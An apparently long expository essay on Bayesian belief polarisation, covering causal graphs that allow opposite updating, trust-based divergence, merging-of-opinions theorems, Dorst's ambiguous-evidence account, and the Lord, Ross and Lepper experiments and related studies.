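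A reader commenting under the blog post raises a similar objection. The commenter argues that hearing a convenient claim should never lower anyone's belief in it, because even a deceitful opponent is slightly more likely to assert the claim if it is true, since being exposed as a fraud is damaging. The conclusion follows if the premise is right, but the premise is an assumption about the opponent that a listener may reasonably reject. If the listener gives deception a probability of 0.5, and thinks that fraudsters announce such results nine times in ten while careful researchers with a genuine result do so only one time in five, the report lowers the listener's belief in the genuine feat from 0.010 to 0.004.

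## Which causal structures allow opposite updating, and how often

Alice and Bob's beliefs about Carol moved apart on a collider, while the two surveyors' beliefs about the leaking pipe moved apart on a graph in which a single fault determined both the state of the pipe and the damp patch. Jern and colleagues worked out which graphs allow this, assuming that two people share the graph and its probability tables and differ only in their priors for the roots. This assumption excludes disputes about the tables themselves, such as the one in Henderson's *Polarization and Disagreement* (2026) between two detectives who disagree about which suspect is more likely to have cramped handwriting.

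### Why some graphs rule it out

The proof puts both people into one graph. Jern and colleagues add a variable β, for background knowledge, with an arrow to every root. It works as a switch: when β = A the roots have person A's priors, and when β = B they have person B's. Person A's likelihood ratio is then

P(D | H, β = A) / P(D | not-H, β = A)

and person B's is the same expression with β = B. Opposite updating requires one ratio to be above 1 and the other below 1.

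The switch affects D only along paths that start at a root. Suppose that every such path runs through H. Once H is known, it blocks all of these paths, so the setting of β adds no information about D and can be dropped from both people's ratios. Each ratio becomes P(D | H) / P(D | not-H), which depends only on tables they agree about, so they must move in the same direction.

In the trivial case where D and H are independent for each person, both ratios equal 1 and nobody's belief changes. Neither argument depends on how many variables the graph has.

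### The three-variable graphs

Jern and colleagues then list the seven graphs that connect H, D and one further variable V and have no arrow from D, since the data come last.

| Arrows | Role of V | Opposite updating? |
|---|---|---|
| H → D, H → V | Another effect of H | No |
| V → H → D | A cause of H | No |
| H → V → D | A link between H and D | No |
| H → V → D, H → D | A link, alongside a direct effect | No |
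| H → D ← V | A second cause of D (collider) | Yes |
| H ← V → D | A common cause | Yes, if V has at least three values |
| V → H, V → D, H → D | A cause of both (triangle) | Yes |

The first four graphs make up Family 1 and the last three make up Family 2. The fourth graph shows that a second influence on the evidence is not enough to allow opposite updating. Suppose the patient's blood sugar affects the cholesterol test but is itself a symptom of the disease. Doctors who agree on how often each disease raises blood sugar can disagree about this patient's blood sugar only because they disagree about the disease. If both assume the patient has Disease 1, they expect the same test results.

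In the common-cause graph, the hypothesis has no effect on the evidence. An earlier conference paper by Jern and colleagues gives the example of two economists considering a proposed bill. Alice assigns a probability of 0.9 to the view that more government spending would help the economy, and Bob assigns it 0.1. They agree that a bill that raises spending has a 0.9 probability of being good policy if that view is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, and that a bill that doesn't raise spending has a 0.5 probability either way. Both also assign a 0.5 probability to this bill raising spending. A study, which they agree is 90% accurate, then finds that it will. Alice's probability that the bill is good policy rises from 0.66 to 0.79, and Bob's falls from 0.34 to 0.21. Both trust the study, but they disagree about whether a bill that raises spending is likely to be good policy.

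The example has two background variables, the right economic theory and the bill's effect on spending, but they can be merged into a single V with four values. A two-valued V would not work. In the supporting material for the conference paper, Jern and colleagues show that with two values

P(H | D) − P(H) = [P(V | D) − P(V)] × [P(H | V) − P(H | not-V)]

The second bracket comes from a table that both people share, so it is the same for both. The first bracket is the change in belief about V, which has the same sign for both people because V and D form a one-arrow graph. This argument fails when V has three values, as the fault in the surveyors' example did (pipe, roof and neither), because the evidence can raise the probability of one value while lowering that of either of the other two.

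In the triangle, V affects the hypothesis and also affects how the evidence bears on it. Suppose two residents disagree about whether their city's institutions are clean. They agree that a mayor is honest with probability 0.9 in a clean city and 0.2 in a corrupt one. They also agree on how likely the city's auditors are to clear the mayor:

| | Honest mayor | Dishonest mayor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean city | 0.9 | 0.2 |
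| Corrupt city | 0.3 | 0.9 |

When the auditors clear the mayor, a resident who gives a clean city a probability of 0.9 raises their probability that the mayor is honest from 0.83 to 0.89. A resident who gives a clean city a probability of 0.1 lowers their probability that the mayor is honest from 0.27 to 0.17.

Alice and Bob polarised over Carol only because they disagreed about both her and the Directory, and because those two disagreements were paired in the right way. The residents' single disagreement, about the city, determines both what they thought of the mayor beforehand and how they interpret the audit, so the mayor's supporters are the people who see the audit as good news. This is one answer to Benoît and Dubra's question of why readings of the evidence should correlate with prior beliefs. But it produces polarisation only for some evidence. If the auditors had condemned the mayor,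 the trusting resident would have fallen to 0.54 and the suspicious one would have risen to 0.63.

### Larger graphs

The proof shows which graphs cannot produce opposite updating. Jern and colleagues conjecture that every other graph can, given suitable probability tables. The wording in the conference paper also lets the number of values of each variable vary. This is necessary because the common-cause graph passes both tests in the proof but cannot produce opposite updating when V has only two values.

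Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, restates the two tests in terms of d-separation, but only as necessary conditions, and does not prove that they are sufficient. With the number of values left open, a fairly short construction seems to settle the matter. There are two cases:

- **H has a path of arrows to D.** A graph that passes the tests also has a path to D from some other root that avoids H, and the two paths must meet. Give the variable where they meet the Directory's table, let each later variable copy the one before it, and make H independent of its own causes. The graph then behaves like a collider.
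- **H has no such path.** H and D must then share an ancestor. Letting the variables pass down the surveyors' three-valued fault from a root reproduces the common-cause graph.

### How often random graphs produce it

A structure might allow opposite updating only when the probabilities are very carefully chosen. To check, Jern and colleagues simulated the three Family 2 graphs, drawing all probabilities either uniformly from 0 to 1 or in a way that favoured values close to 0 or 1. They ran 20,000 trials for each graph with each method. In each trial, they drew a set of probability tables at random, drew separate priors for two people, and let both observe D. They counted a divergence if the higher of the two beliefs in H rose and the lower fell, each by more than 0.00001.

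| Graph | Even draws | Mostly extreme draws |
|---|---|---|
| Collider | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| Common cause, four-valued V | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| Triangle | 8.0% | 6.4% |

Convergence is exactly as common as divergence in these simulations. Jern and colleagues prove this by swapping the labels on the two outcomes of D, which turns every case of divergence into an equally probable case of convergence. Opposite updating of either kind therefore occurs about twice as often as the table shows.

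The collider's 9.1% can be derived by hand. With even draws, the evidence is as likely to favour H as to count against it in each state of V, so half of all random colliders have a sign reversal. Given a sign reversal, two randomly drawn priors for V fall on opposite sides of the threshold about 36% of the time. Both conditions therefore hold in about 18% of all cases, and half of those are divergences, which gives about 9%.

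The rate depends on assumptions about how to draw the colliders and the priors at random. If real colliders were all like the wet lawn, where neither cause ever makes the effect less likely, the rate would be zero. If the two people always had priors of 0.9 and 0.1 for V, about 43% of random colliders would move them in opposite directions. The count also includes changes far too small for a questionnaire to detect, and pairs who started on the same side of 0.5. With even draws, only about half of the collider's divergences are between people who started on opposite sides, which is belief polarisation in the strict sense.

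The simulations show that opposite updating doesn't depend on finely tuned probability tables, though they don't measure how often people encounter it. Jern and colleagues suggest that researchers could collect a large set of networks describing everyday problems and count how many produce divergence, but they did not do this.

### Polarisation from trust alone

One noisy report cannot polarise two people about H, but Henderson and Gebharter show that two conflicting reports can, even if the people differ only in how much they trust each source.

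Their graph has an arrow from H to each report and a separate root for the reliability of each source. Each source is either reliable or a randomiser, as in their model of a single report, and *a* is again the probability that a randomiser reports in favour of H. The sources are independent, so the likelihood ratios multiply. If source 1 reports in favour of H and source 2 reports against it, and an observer gives them probabilities r₁ and r₂ of being reliable, the combined ratio is

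[1 + r₁ / (a × (1 − r₁))] / [1 + r₂ / ((1 − a) × (1 − r₂))]

In their example *a* is 0.4, and Alice and Bob differ only modestly in whom they trust.

| | Trust in source 1 | Trust in source 2 | Likelihood ratio | H, before | H, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Bob | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

If Alice and Bob had both started at 0.50, they would have ended at 0.69 and 0.43. The first report alone raises both their probabilities for H and the second alone lowers them, but the first has more effect on Alice and the second has more effect on Bob. Taken as one piece of evidence, the pair of reports has a sign reversal, because H is true if only source 1 is reliable and false if only source 2 is.

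When *a* is 0.5, an observer's belief moves towards the source they trust more. If observers' levels of trust are random, a quarter of pairs then diverge. Henderson and Gebharter show that this is the maximum for this model. The proportion is lower for other values of *a*, and when one side has more reports than the other.

The mechanism works only if at least one of the two people trusts one source more than the other. If each person trusts the two sources equally, at whatever level, the direction of any change depends only on *a*, so they cannot move apart. Henderson and Gebharter themselves note that this makes the model more plausible for jurors weighing the police against a forensic laboratory, or for readers of rival newspapers, than for experiments that give people two unfamiliar studies in the same format.

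In the model, a person's trust in a source is also independent of their belief in H. This keeps bias out, but it means that when believers in H trust the sources that support it, they do so only by coincidence.

### Camps that disagree about several questions

Shared evidence can create such a correlation where none existed. Freeborn calls the result factionalisation, in which people's opinions on separate questions spread out and become correlated. His motivating example is a population in which the same people doubt both vaccines and human-caused climate change, perhaps because they distrust scientific institutions.

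In his simplest model, a collider, the reading on a barometer depends on whether the air pressure is low and whether the barometer is accurate. The probability of a low reading is 0.9 if the pressure is low and the barometer is accurate, or if neither is true, and 0.1 otherwise. The calculation for four hypothetical people who see a low reading shows how the sorting works.

| | Pressure is low: before, after | Barometer is accurate: before, after |
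|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.80, 0.92 | 0.80, 0.92 |
| Person 2 | 0.80, 0.58 | 0.20, 0.42 |
| Person 3 | 0.20, 0.42 | 0.80, 0.58 |
| Person 4 | 0.20, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.08 |

Before the reading, people's opinions about the weather don't predict their opinions about the barometer. Afterwards, the two people who think low pressure more likely than not give the barometer an average probability of 0.67 of being accurate, and the other two give it 0.33. Everyone has learned that the two claims are probably either both true or both false. People who thought one claim likely and the other unlikely therefore move towards the middle, while people who thought both likely or both unlikely become more extreme. When the next reading arrives, those who believe the pressure is low will also tend to trust the barometer.

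Freeborn simulated 40 people whose initial opinions were spread evenly, and their opinions gathered into two clusters. In a second simulation, of 60 people, the barometer's accuracy depended on whether it was aneroid and whether aneroid barometers are reliable. Opinions about those two factors split into four clusters, although all the evidence was about the barometer's reading.

Freeborn argues that rational people who share evidence should never expect their opinions to scatter in all directions without becoming correlated. Even when their opinions on individual questions move apart, he says, they should expect their probabilities for all combinations of answers, taken together, to move closer. He proves this only for the expected distance, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and notes that surprising evidence can still increase the distance.

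But he then extends the result to a second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for which it doesn't hold in general. Suppose Nora gives rain a probability of 0.5 and rules out the sprinkler, while Omar gives the sprinkler 0.4 and rules out rain. Their divergence starts at about 0.45, on a scale from 0 (identical beliefs) to 1 (no overlap). Seeing a dry lawn would reduce it to 0, and seeing a wet one would raise it to 1. Nora thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so she should expect the divergence to rise to 0.5 on average.

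The LessWrong post *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* makes a broader objection to such models. It argues that real ideological sorting is often predictable, whereas a Bayesian's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. Freeborn's simulated people obey this constraint. They can't foresee which way their opinion of the weather will move, because they don't know what the barometer will show. The model therefore doesn't explain the views of someone who can predict which camp they will join.

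## What happens as evidence accumulates

After seeing the damp patch near the ceiling, the two surveyors put the probability of a leaking pipe at 0.69 and 0.33. Suppose they now get into the loft and find that the roof is sound. That leaves either a leaking pipe or no leak.

| | Surveyor who thought the roof sound | Surveyor who suspected the roof | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
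| After the patch | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| After ruling out the roof | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The gap between the surveyors has shrunk from 0.36 to 0.16, and the one who suspected the roof now gives a leaking pipe the higher probability. That surveyor had given "no leak" a prior probability of only 0.06, so with the roof ruled out, the pipe is almost the only explanation left. Another test could reduce their remaining disagreement about whether there is a leak. If the pipe failed a pressure test that leaking pipes fail nine times as often as sound ones, both would give a leaking pipe a probability of about 0.98 or higher.

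The same happens to Alice and Bob if they learn that the Directory is reputable. Alice's probability that Carol is qualified goes from 0.90 to 0.93, and Bob's goes from 0.21 to 0.86. Their probabilities are now closer together than before they read the résumé, because they have the same likelihood ratio once they know the state of the second cause.

### Evidence that cannot separate the causes

Now suppose that nobody can get into the loft, and the surveyors can only take readings with a moisture meter. High readings are more common in a house with a leak, but equally common whether the leak is in the pipe or the roof. Enough high readings will rule out "no leak". The first surveyor then gives the pipe a probability of 0.82 and the second gives it 0.33. Further readings won't change either figure, so the gap of 0.49 will remain.

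Danenberg gives the general rule for a long series of independent signals of the same kind. In the limit, each person assigns zero probability to every possibility except the true one and any others that would produce the same pattern of signals. The remaining possibilities keep the same relative probabilities as in that person's prior. If only the true one remains, everyone agrees, but if others remain, people's beliefs still depend on their priors however many signals they see.

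His main example has two people with opinions about economic policy and immigration policy. For each issue, the best policy is either liberal or conservative. The first person assigns probability 3/8 to the liberal policy being best on both issues, 1/8 to the conservative policy being best on both, and 1/4 to each of the two mixtures. The second person has the same numbers with liberal and conservative swapped. Both then learn only that the mixtures are wrong. On each issue, the first person's probability for the liberal policy rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and the second person's falls from 3/8 to 1/4.

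The two observers have polarised on both issues at once, and more evidence of the same kind will never bring their beliefs back together. Danenberg proves that when each of two issues has two possible answers, only evidence that the answers go together in this way can cause lasting polarisation on both. He suggests that people may polarise as they come to see mixed political positions as inconsistent.

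But these two people do not move in opposite directions on everything. Both double their probability that conservative policies are best on both issues, one from 1/8 to 1/4 and the other from 3/8 to 3/4. Both have to move up because Danenberg's rule raises the probability of every surviving possibility for everyone and reduces the rest to zero. For two people to move in opposite directions on a claim, the claim has to cover at least one possibility that survives and one that doesn't.

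A leaking pipe is a single possibility. If the surveyors had used the moisture meter but never seen the patch, both would have become more confident that a pipe was leaking, ending at 0.87 and 0.43. The second surveyor ends below 0.40 only because of the patch, which was more probable with a leaking roof than with a leaking pipe. From many independent observations with those same probabilities, the surveyors would eventually have learned whether the pipe or the roof was leaking.

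### The merging theorem

The usual reason for expecting rational disagreements to disappear is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) summarises it as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

*Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) gives conditions under which one person, P, assigns probability 1 to merging with another, Q. Merging means that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks towards zero. The two see the same evidence, and Q never gives zero probability to an observation that P thinks possible. The evidence is increasing, which means that each stage adds detail to the one before, and complete, which means that it would eventually settle every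 question on which they have opinions. Finally, P's beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to Q's, which means that if Q gives an event zero probability, P does too.

The theorem guarantees only that P expects agreement. For Q to expect it too, Q's beliefs must also be absolutely continuous with respect to P's. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem in terms of forecasts of future data, and unless the evidence is complete, the theorem guarantees agreement only about those forecasts. The surveyors with the moisture meter will come to agree about the next reading, but not about the pipe.

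Merging also concerns all events together, so people can move apart on one question while coming closer overall. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts learn which candidates have won their primaries. Their probabilities that the first party will win the election move from 0.46 and 0.58 to 0.33 and 0.67, but their largest disagreement about any event falls from 0.63 to 0.33.

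Nielsen and Stewart's own theorem covers the case without absolute continuity. Suppose Ben is certain that a coin is fair. Ann gives this a probability of 0.7 and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over every possible bias. Both think that any finite sequence of heads and tails could occur, but only Ben gives zero probability to the long-run share of heads being anything other than one half.

According to the theorem, Ann should give a probability of 0.7 to her opinions merging with Ben's and 0.3 to their largest disagreement approaching 1. If the coin is fair, she will come to agree with Ben. If it is biased, she will become sure that it is, while Ben will keep attributing the surplus of heads to luck. Ben is certain that they will come to agree. Both give zero probability to any other outcome, such as a lasting moderate disagreement.

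Nielsen and Stewart argue that ruling things out need not make Ben dogmatic or irrational, because when the possibilities form a continuum, nobody can give all of them a positive probability. They also note that absolute continuity has little to do with how close two opinions are. It fails if Q gives an event a probability of zero and P gives it one in a million, but it can hold if P gives the event 0.99 and Q gives it 0.01.

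This shows that the theorem does not make lasting disagreement irrational in general. But it does little to explain why people like the surveyors keep disagreeing, since neither has ruled out anything the other thinks possible. Their disagreement lasts because the evidence is incomplete.

### Agreeing about the data but not about the cause

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study a less obvious kind of incomplete evidence. Two people watch an endless series of signals, each either *a* or *b*, to find out whether theory A or theory B is true. If they know how often each theory would produce *a*, they will learn which one is true. Acemoglu and colleagues assume instead that the two people are slightly unsure about these frequencies and don't completely rule out any frequency under either theory.

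The two people will still learn the long-run share of *a* signals, ρ, and will agree about future signals, as Blackwell and Dubins proved. But each person's final belief in theory A is

P(A | all signals) = 1 / (1 + [P(B) / P(A)] × [f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ)])

where f_A(ρ) is the probability density that the person gave beforehand to the share ρ if theory A is true, and f_B(ρ) is the same for theory B. The infinite series of signals therefore amounts to a single observation with a finite likelihood ratio. The priors for A and B never wash out, and if two people have ratios on opposite sides of 1, they will move in opposite directions and stay there.

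This takes little uncertainty, as one of the paper's examples shows once some numbers are filled in. Both people are 99% sure that the signals are informative and that the true theory's own signal (*a* for theory A, *b* for theory B) appears at a rate within a narrow range. The first expects 69–71% and the second 74–76%. Both give the remaining 1% to the possibility that the signals are uninformative, in which case every rate is equally likely under both theories. The first person's prior for theory A is 1/3 and the second's is 2/3.

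| Long-run share of *a* | First person's belief in A | Second person's belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | above 0.999 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.33 | above 0.999 |

The first person expected a share of exactly 70% if theory A is true. The second person did not expect that share under either theory, so they conclude that the signals are uninformative and return to their prior belief. Before seeing any signals, each person is about 99% sure that they will learn the truth and about as sure that the other won't.

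Acemoglu and colleagues argue that people do reason in a way that lets 70% convince them when 75% would not. For example, radioactive residue at three sites in a country would be strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, but residue in every building would suggest that something was wrong with the detectors.

They prove that in any such model with known frequencies, an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty of the right kind can produce substantial lasting disagreement. In one family of models, agreement fails if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but holds if it falls off as fast as in a normal distribution. Even when agreement eventually fails, the two people's beliefs may first be very close for a long time. The model also assumes that people can check how the signals work only by watching more of them. Testing the signals on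 cases with known answers would do for these two people what opening the loft did for the surveyors.

All of these results assume that people keep looking at the same evidence, which they may have little reason to do. *Belief patterns with information processing* describes a 2019 model by Nimark and Sundaresan in which rational people choose their own signals. They choose signals that tend to reinforce their existing beliefs, and the surer they are, the less informative those signals are. People who start out identical in the model can end up in opposing groups.

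### What a Bayesian can foresee

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) accepts that Bayesians can polarise on shared evidence and keep disagreeing. He makes the objection already raised against Freeborn's model, that people can often predict which way their own opinions will move.

In standard models, a Bayesian's expected change in belief is zero, because their prior equals the probability-weighted average of their possible posteriors. Dorst calls this Reflection, also known as the martingale property. The surveyors' beliefs satisfy it. If there had been no damp patch, the first surveyor's belief in the leaking pipe would have fallen to 0.25 and the second's would have risen to 0.60.

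| | P(patch) | Pipe, if there is a patch | Pipe, if there is no patch | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyor who thinks the roof sound | 0.348 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Surveyor who suspects the roof | 0.732 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In both rows, the average is 0.24 + 0.16. The first number is the probability that the pipe is leaking and there is a patch, and the second is the probability that it is leaking and there is no patch, so they have to add up to the probability that the pipe is leaking.

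People can satisfy Reflection and still have some idea which way their confidence will move. The surveyor who suspects the roof thinks there is a 73% chance of becoming less confident in the pipe and a 27% chance of becoming more confident. But the fall would be 0.07 and the rise would be 0.20, so the expected change is zero.

It also applies only to a person's own beliefs. The surveyor who thinks the roof is sound doesn't expect a patch, and so expects the other surveyor's probability for the pipe to rise from 0.40 to 0.50 on average. The other surveyor expects the first one's to rise to 0.57, but neither can foresee the shift in their own.

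Dorst gives several examples of people who seem to break the rule. He could predict that reading a book by Steven Pinker would make him more optimistic about the economic system, and that reading one by Thomas Piketty would make him less optimistic. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school in 1961. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion, but he could have predicted that going to Oxford would make him more likely to accept the distinction, even though choosing Oxford was no evidence that it was sound. Dorst thinks that he and an old friend could also have predicted how their views on guns would change. They started with similar views, then one went to a liberal university and the other to a conservative town.

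In these cases the two sides mostly see different evidence, and a standard Bayesian can allow for that. But Reflection still applies to each person separately. If Cohen expected Oxford to give him good reasons for accepting the distinction, he should already have been leaning towards it.

The objection is therefore about predictable drift. It doesn't affect the surveyors, or Alice and Bob, whose beliefs moved apart in response to a particular piece of evidence that might have turned out differently.

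### Ambiguous evidence

One response is that predictable drift is irrational. Dorst thinks it can be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, by which he means a rational person may be unsure how confident the evidence should make them.

In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. She gets a solvable string if a fair coin lands heads and an unsolvable one if it lands tails. If she finds a word, she knows the string is solvable. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may have missed an obvious one.

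Suppose she finds half of the words that exist. In the standard treatment, she learns only whether she found one. If she didn't, her probability that there is a word should fall to 1/3. Dorst adds that a solvable string may look like a word in ways she should respond to, even though she can't tell for certain whether it does. In his model, her probability should rise to 2/3 if there is a word she missed.

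| | Chance | Belief in a word, standard model | Belief in a word, Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| She misses a word | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Haley can therefore expect the search to make her more confident that there is a word, which violates the Reflection principle. But the beliefs in the last column are always at least as accurate as those in the standard model, and more accurate when she misses a word.

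Dorst proves that this extends beyond puzzles. He counts an update as rational if the person expects beforehand that it will make their beliefs at least as accurate and their decisions at least as good. If rational people are always certain what it is rational to believe, the updates that pass this test are exactly those that obey Reflection, but if they can be unsure, an update can pass the test and still be predictable.

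Small shifts of this kind add up. If a person's average confidence in a hundred independent claims goes from 0.50 to 0.58, they should become more than 90% confident that most of the claims are true. Dorst applies this to politics by looking at how people search for flaws in arguments. He told MIT News that finding a flaw in a study is clear evidence against it, while failing to find one can leave a person unsure what to think. Someone who mostly scrutinises the other side's studies will find more flaws in them, and can expect to drift towards their own side even if each search is a sensible way to look for the truth.

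### Replies to Dorst

The LessWrong post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* argues that the ambiguity disappears once someone says exactly what Haley observes. In Dorst's model a string looks like a word if and only if it can be completed, so she can't observe whether it looks like a word, or she would know the answer. She can observe whether it *seems* word-like to her. The post argues that she should have prior probabilities for every combination of what she might notice and whether there is a word.

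Suppose strings seem word-like to Haley in 60% of the cases where she misses a word and 30% of the cases where there isn't one. If she finds nothing, her confidence that there is a word should be 0.50 when the string seems word-like and 0.22 when it doesn't. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.45. Including the 0.25 chance that she finds a word, her average confidence is still exactly 0.50.

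A commenter under the post proposes a bet against anyone who expects their probability of heads to rise from 0.50 to an average of 0.52. The commenter would pay them $0.50 for a contract worth $1 if the coin landed heads, and $0.48 for a contract worth $1 if it landed tails, to be handed over after the search. Together the two contracts cost $0.98 and are certain to pay $1.

Haley has a good reason to turn this down: she currently gives tails a probability of 0.50, so the second contract is worth $0.50 to her, whenever she has to hand it over. A reply to the comment anticipates this and asks why she wouldn't accept $0.49 for a contract that she expects to value at less, on average, a moment later. In Dorst's model, her valuation will fall only if the coin landed heads, in which case the contract is worthless. If it landed tails, she will value the contract at $0.67. Selling for $0.49 would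 therefore lose her a cent on average.

In Dorst's model, strangely, Haley knows in advance that her later probabilities for tails will be too low on average, but she cannot correct them. If she noticed that she was 2/3 confident there was a word, and knew that this was rational, she could work out that there must be a word, since 2/3 is rational only when there is one. Dorst prevents this by assuming that she can't be sure her confidence is rational. The critics would have her treat her own confidence as one more observation, check how often it has been right, and adjust, which would remove the drift if she can do it.

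The post accepts that real people can't keep track of prior probabilities for everything they might notice, and that their opinions may drift predictably as a result. It treats this drift as a sign that their reasoning has fallen short somewhere, whereas Dorst thinks that a person who can't tell how to read the evidence may be reasoning as well as anyone could reasonably expect.

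## The classic polarisation experiments and their replications

Many of the models above are meant to explain the 1979 death penalty experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents both reported becoming more convinced after reading the same two conflicting studies. Theorists still start from this result, for example in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) and *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026). Participants in later experiments also reported becoming more convinced, but when researchers measured their views before and after the reading, the two groups mostly had not moved apart.

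### The death penalty experiment

In an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the original procedure. Lord and colleagues first surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class, asking what they thought of the death penalty, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They then recruited 24 supporters and 24 opponents whose answers were strong and consistent.

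Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One method compared murder rates before and after 14 states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, each pair having one state with the death penalty and one without. The researchers varied which conclusion came first and which method came first, so each method supported deterrence for some students and opposed it for others.

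The students worked through the two studies one at a time, each in two stages. The first card gave only the study's finding, and the students rated how far it had changed their attitude to the death penalty and their belief in its deterrent effect, on scales from −8 to 8. The second card described the method and the criticisms of it. The students then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote short essays explaining their answers, and rated their change of view again.

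The materials that Guess and Coppock adapted from the original illustrate the second stage. In one report, the murder rate was higher in the death penalty state in eight of the ten pairs of states. Critics complained that a different ten pairs might have given the opposite result. The researchers replied that they had tried another ten and found the same pattern in seven. The students therefore judged the finding alongside a criticism and a reply, so they had some choice about what to take seriously.

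Each camp gave better ratings to the study that agreed with it:

| Average rating, from −8 to 8 | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: the study that found deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: the study that found none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

The opponents were not very impressed by either study. They rated the study that supported their view at about zero and the other well below zero.

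The changes in attitude that the students reported are less simple. Positive numbers here mean a shift towards the death penalty.

| Average reported change in attitude | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding only: deterrence | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Finding only: no deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| With details and criticisms: deterrence | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| With details and criticisms: no deterrence | 0.7 | −0.8 |
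| Both studies, with details and criticisms | 1.5 | −1.7 |

When the students knew only the findings, both camps shifted their views towards each study's finding. Even opponents reported a small shift towards the death penalty after learning that a study had found a deterrent effect. But each camp reacted more to the finding it liked, so after both findings, supporters reported a net shift of 0.6 towards the death penalty and opponents 0.5 away from it. Two conflicting reports also polarise people in Henderson and Gebharter's model when each person trusts a different source.

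Once the students had read the details and criticisms, however, supporters reported moving towards the death penalty after each study, and opponents reported moving away from it. The answers about deterrence followed much the same pattern, ending up at 1.4 for supporters and −1.8 for opponents. A full explanation of the experiment should therefore account for the effect of the second card as well as the final averages that most summaries quote.

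Lord and colleagues called the process biased assimilation, meaning that people rate evidence by how well it fits their beliefs and then use the rating to strengthen those beliefs. Guess and Coppock point out that the ratings alone are evidence only of the first step, because a person can think poorly of a study and still move towards its conclusion. The second juror in the earlier example did this, trusting the witness less after the testimony but becoming more confident that the defendant was guilty.

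### Experiments with a single piece of evidence

Four years earlier, the psychologist Daniel Batson had reported a more dramatic result. He was testing a 1956 claim that committed believers often become more convinced when they meet undeniable evidence against their belief. Primate Research's *Rational processing or rationalization?* (2012), a post on a campaigner's blog, describes the experiment and quotes from Batson's paper. Batson gave 50 girls in the youth programme of a Presbyterian church in New Jersey invented evidence that seemed to disprove the divinity of Jesus. The evidence strengthened the belief of the most committed girls.

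Batson distinguishes believers who reject such evidence, who are unmoved, from believers who accept it as true, who may become more fervent. Ignoring a report one thinks is false is easy to defend, but it is much harder to defend accepting a report that one's religion is mistaken and then believing in it more strongly. The experiment only weakly supports this surprising claim, since it had just 50 girls, all from one church programme, and any subgroup of them is small. Batson also linked the effect to proclaiming one's beliefs in public, and a girl who had done that might have had reasons to restate her faith unrelated to how probable she thought it was.

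Scott Plous (1991) asked supporters and opponents of nuclear power to read about an accident that had stopped short of catastrophe. Supporters tended to notice that the safeguards had worked, while opponents tended to notice that the accident had happened at all, and the two camps moved further apart. Unlike Batson's evidence, a near miss supports both sides, because something went wrong but the last line of defence held.

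### Experiments on other topics

Jern and colleagues list several other experiments that gave people mixed evidence, on topics that ranged from caffeine to the Kennedy assassination.

Liberman and Chaiken (1992) presented two conflicting studies of the effects of caffeine. Coffee drinkers, who had a stake in the question, ended up less convinced that caffeine was harmful than people who did not drink coffee. McHoskey (1995) presented arguments that Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy alone and arguments that there was a conspiracy. People on each side found their own theory better supported and reported moving towards it. Munro and Ditto (1997) gave people with high and low prejudice against gay people two invented studies, one supporting a stereotype and one contradicting it. Both groups favoured the study that matched their attitude and reported that their views had grown stronger.

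*Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) reports two experiments on affirmative action and gun control. Participants argued against the points they disagreed with and accepted the others without much criticism. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to choose their own side's. Attitudes became more extreme, especially among people who started with the strongest views. Taber, Cann and Kucsova (2009) extended the work to eight issues. Attitudes again polarised, and the bias against opposing arguments was greater among people with strong views and among those who knew more about politics.

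Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how the bias in ratings arises. In their two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, made more attempts to refute them, and then judged them to be weaker. This fits the death penalty experiment, where the camps split most clearly after the second card had supplied material for a refutation. Dorst's account of polarisation relies on the same behaviour, with people searching harder for flaws in the other side's studies.

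### Reported change and measured change

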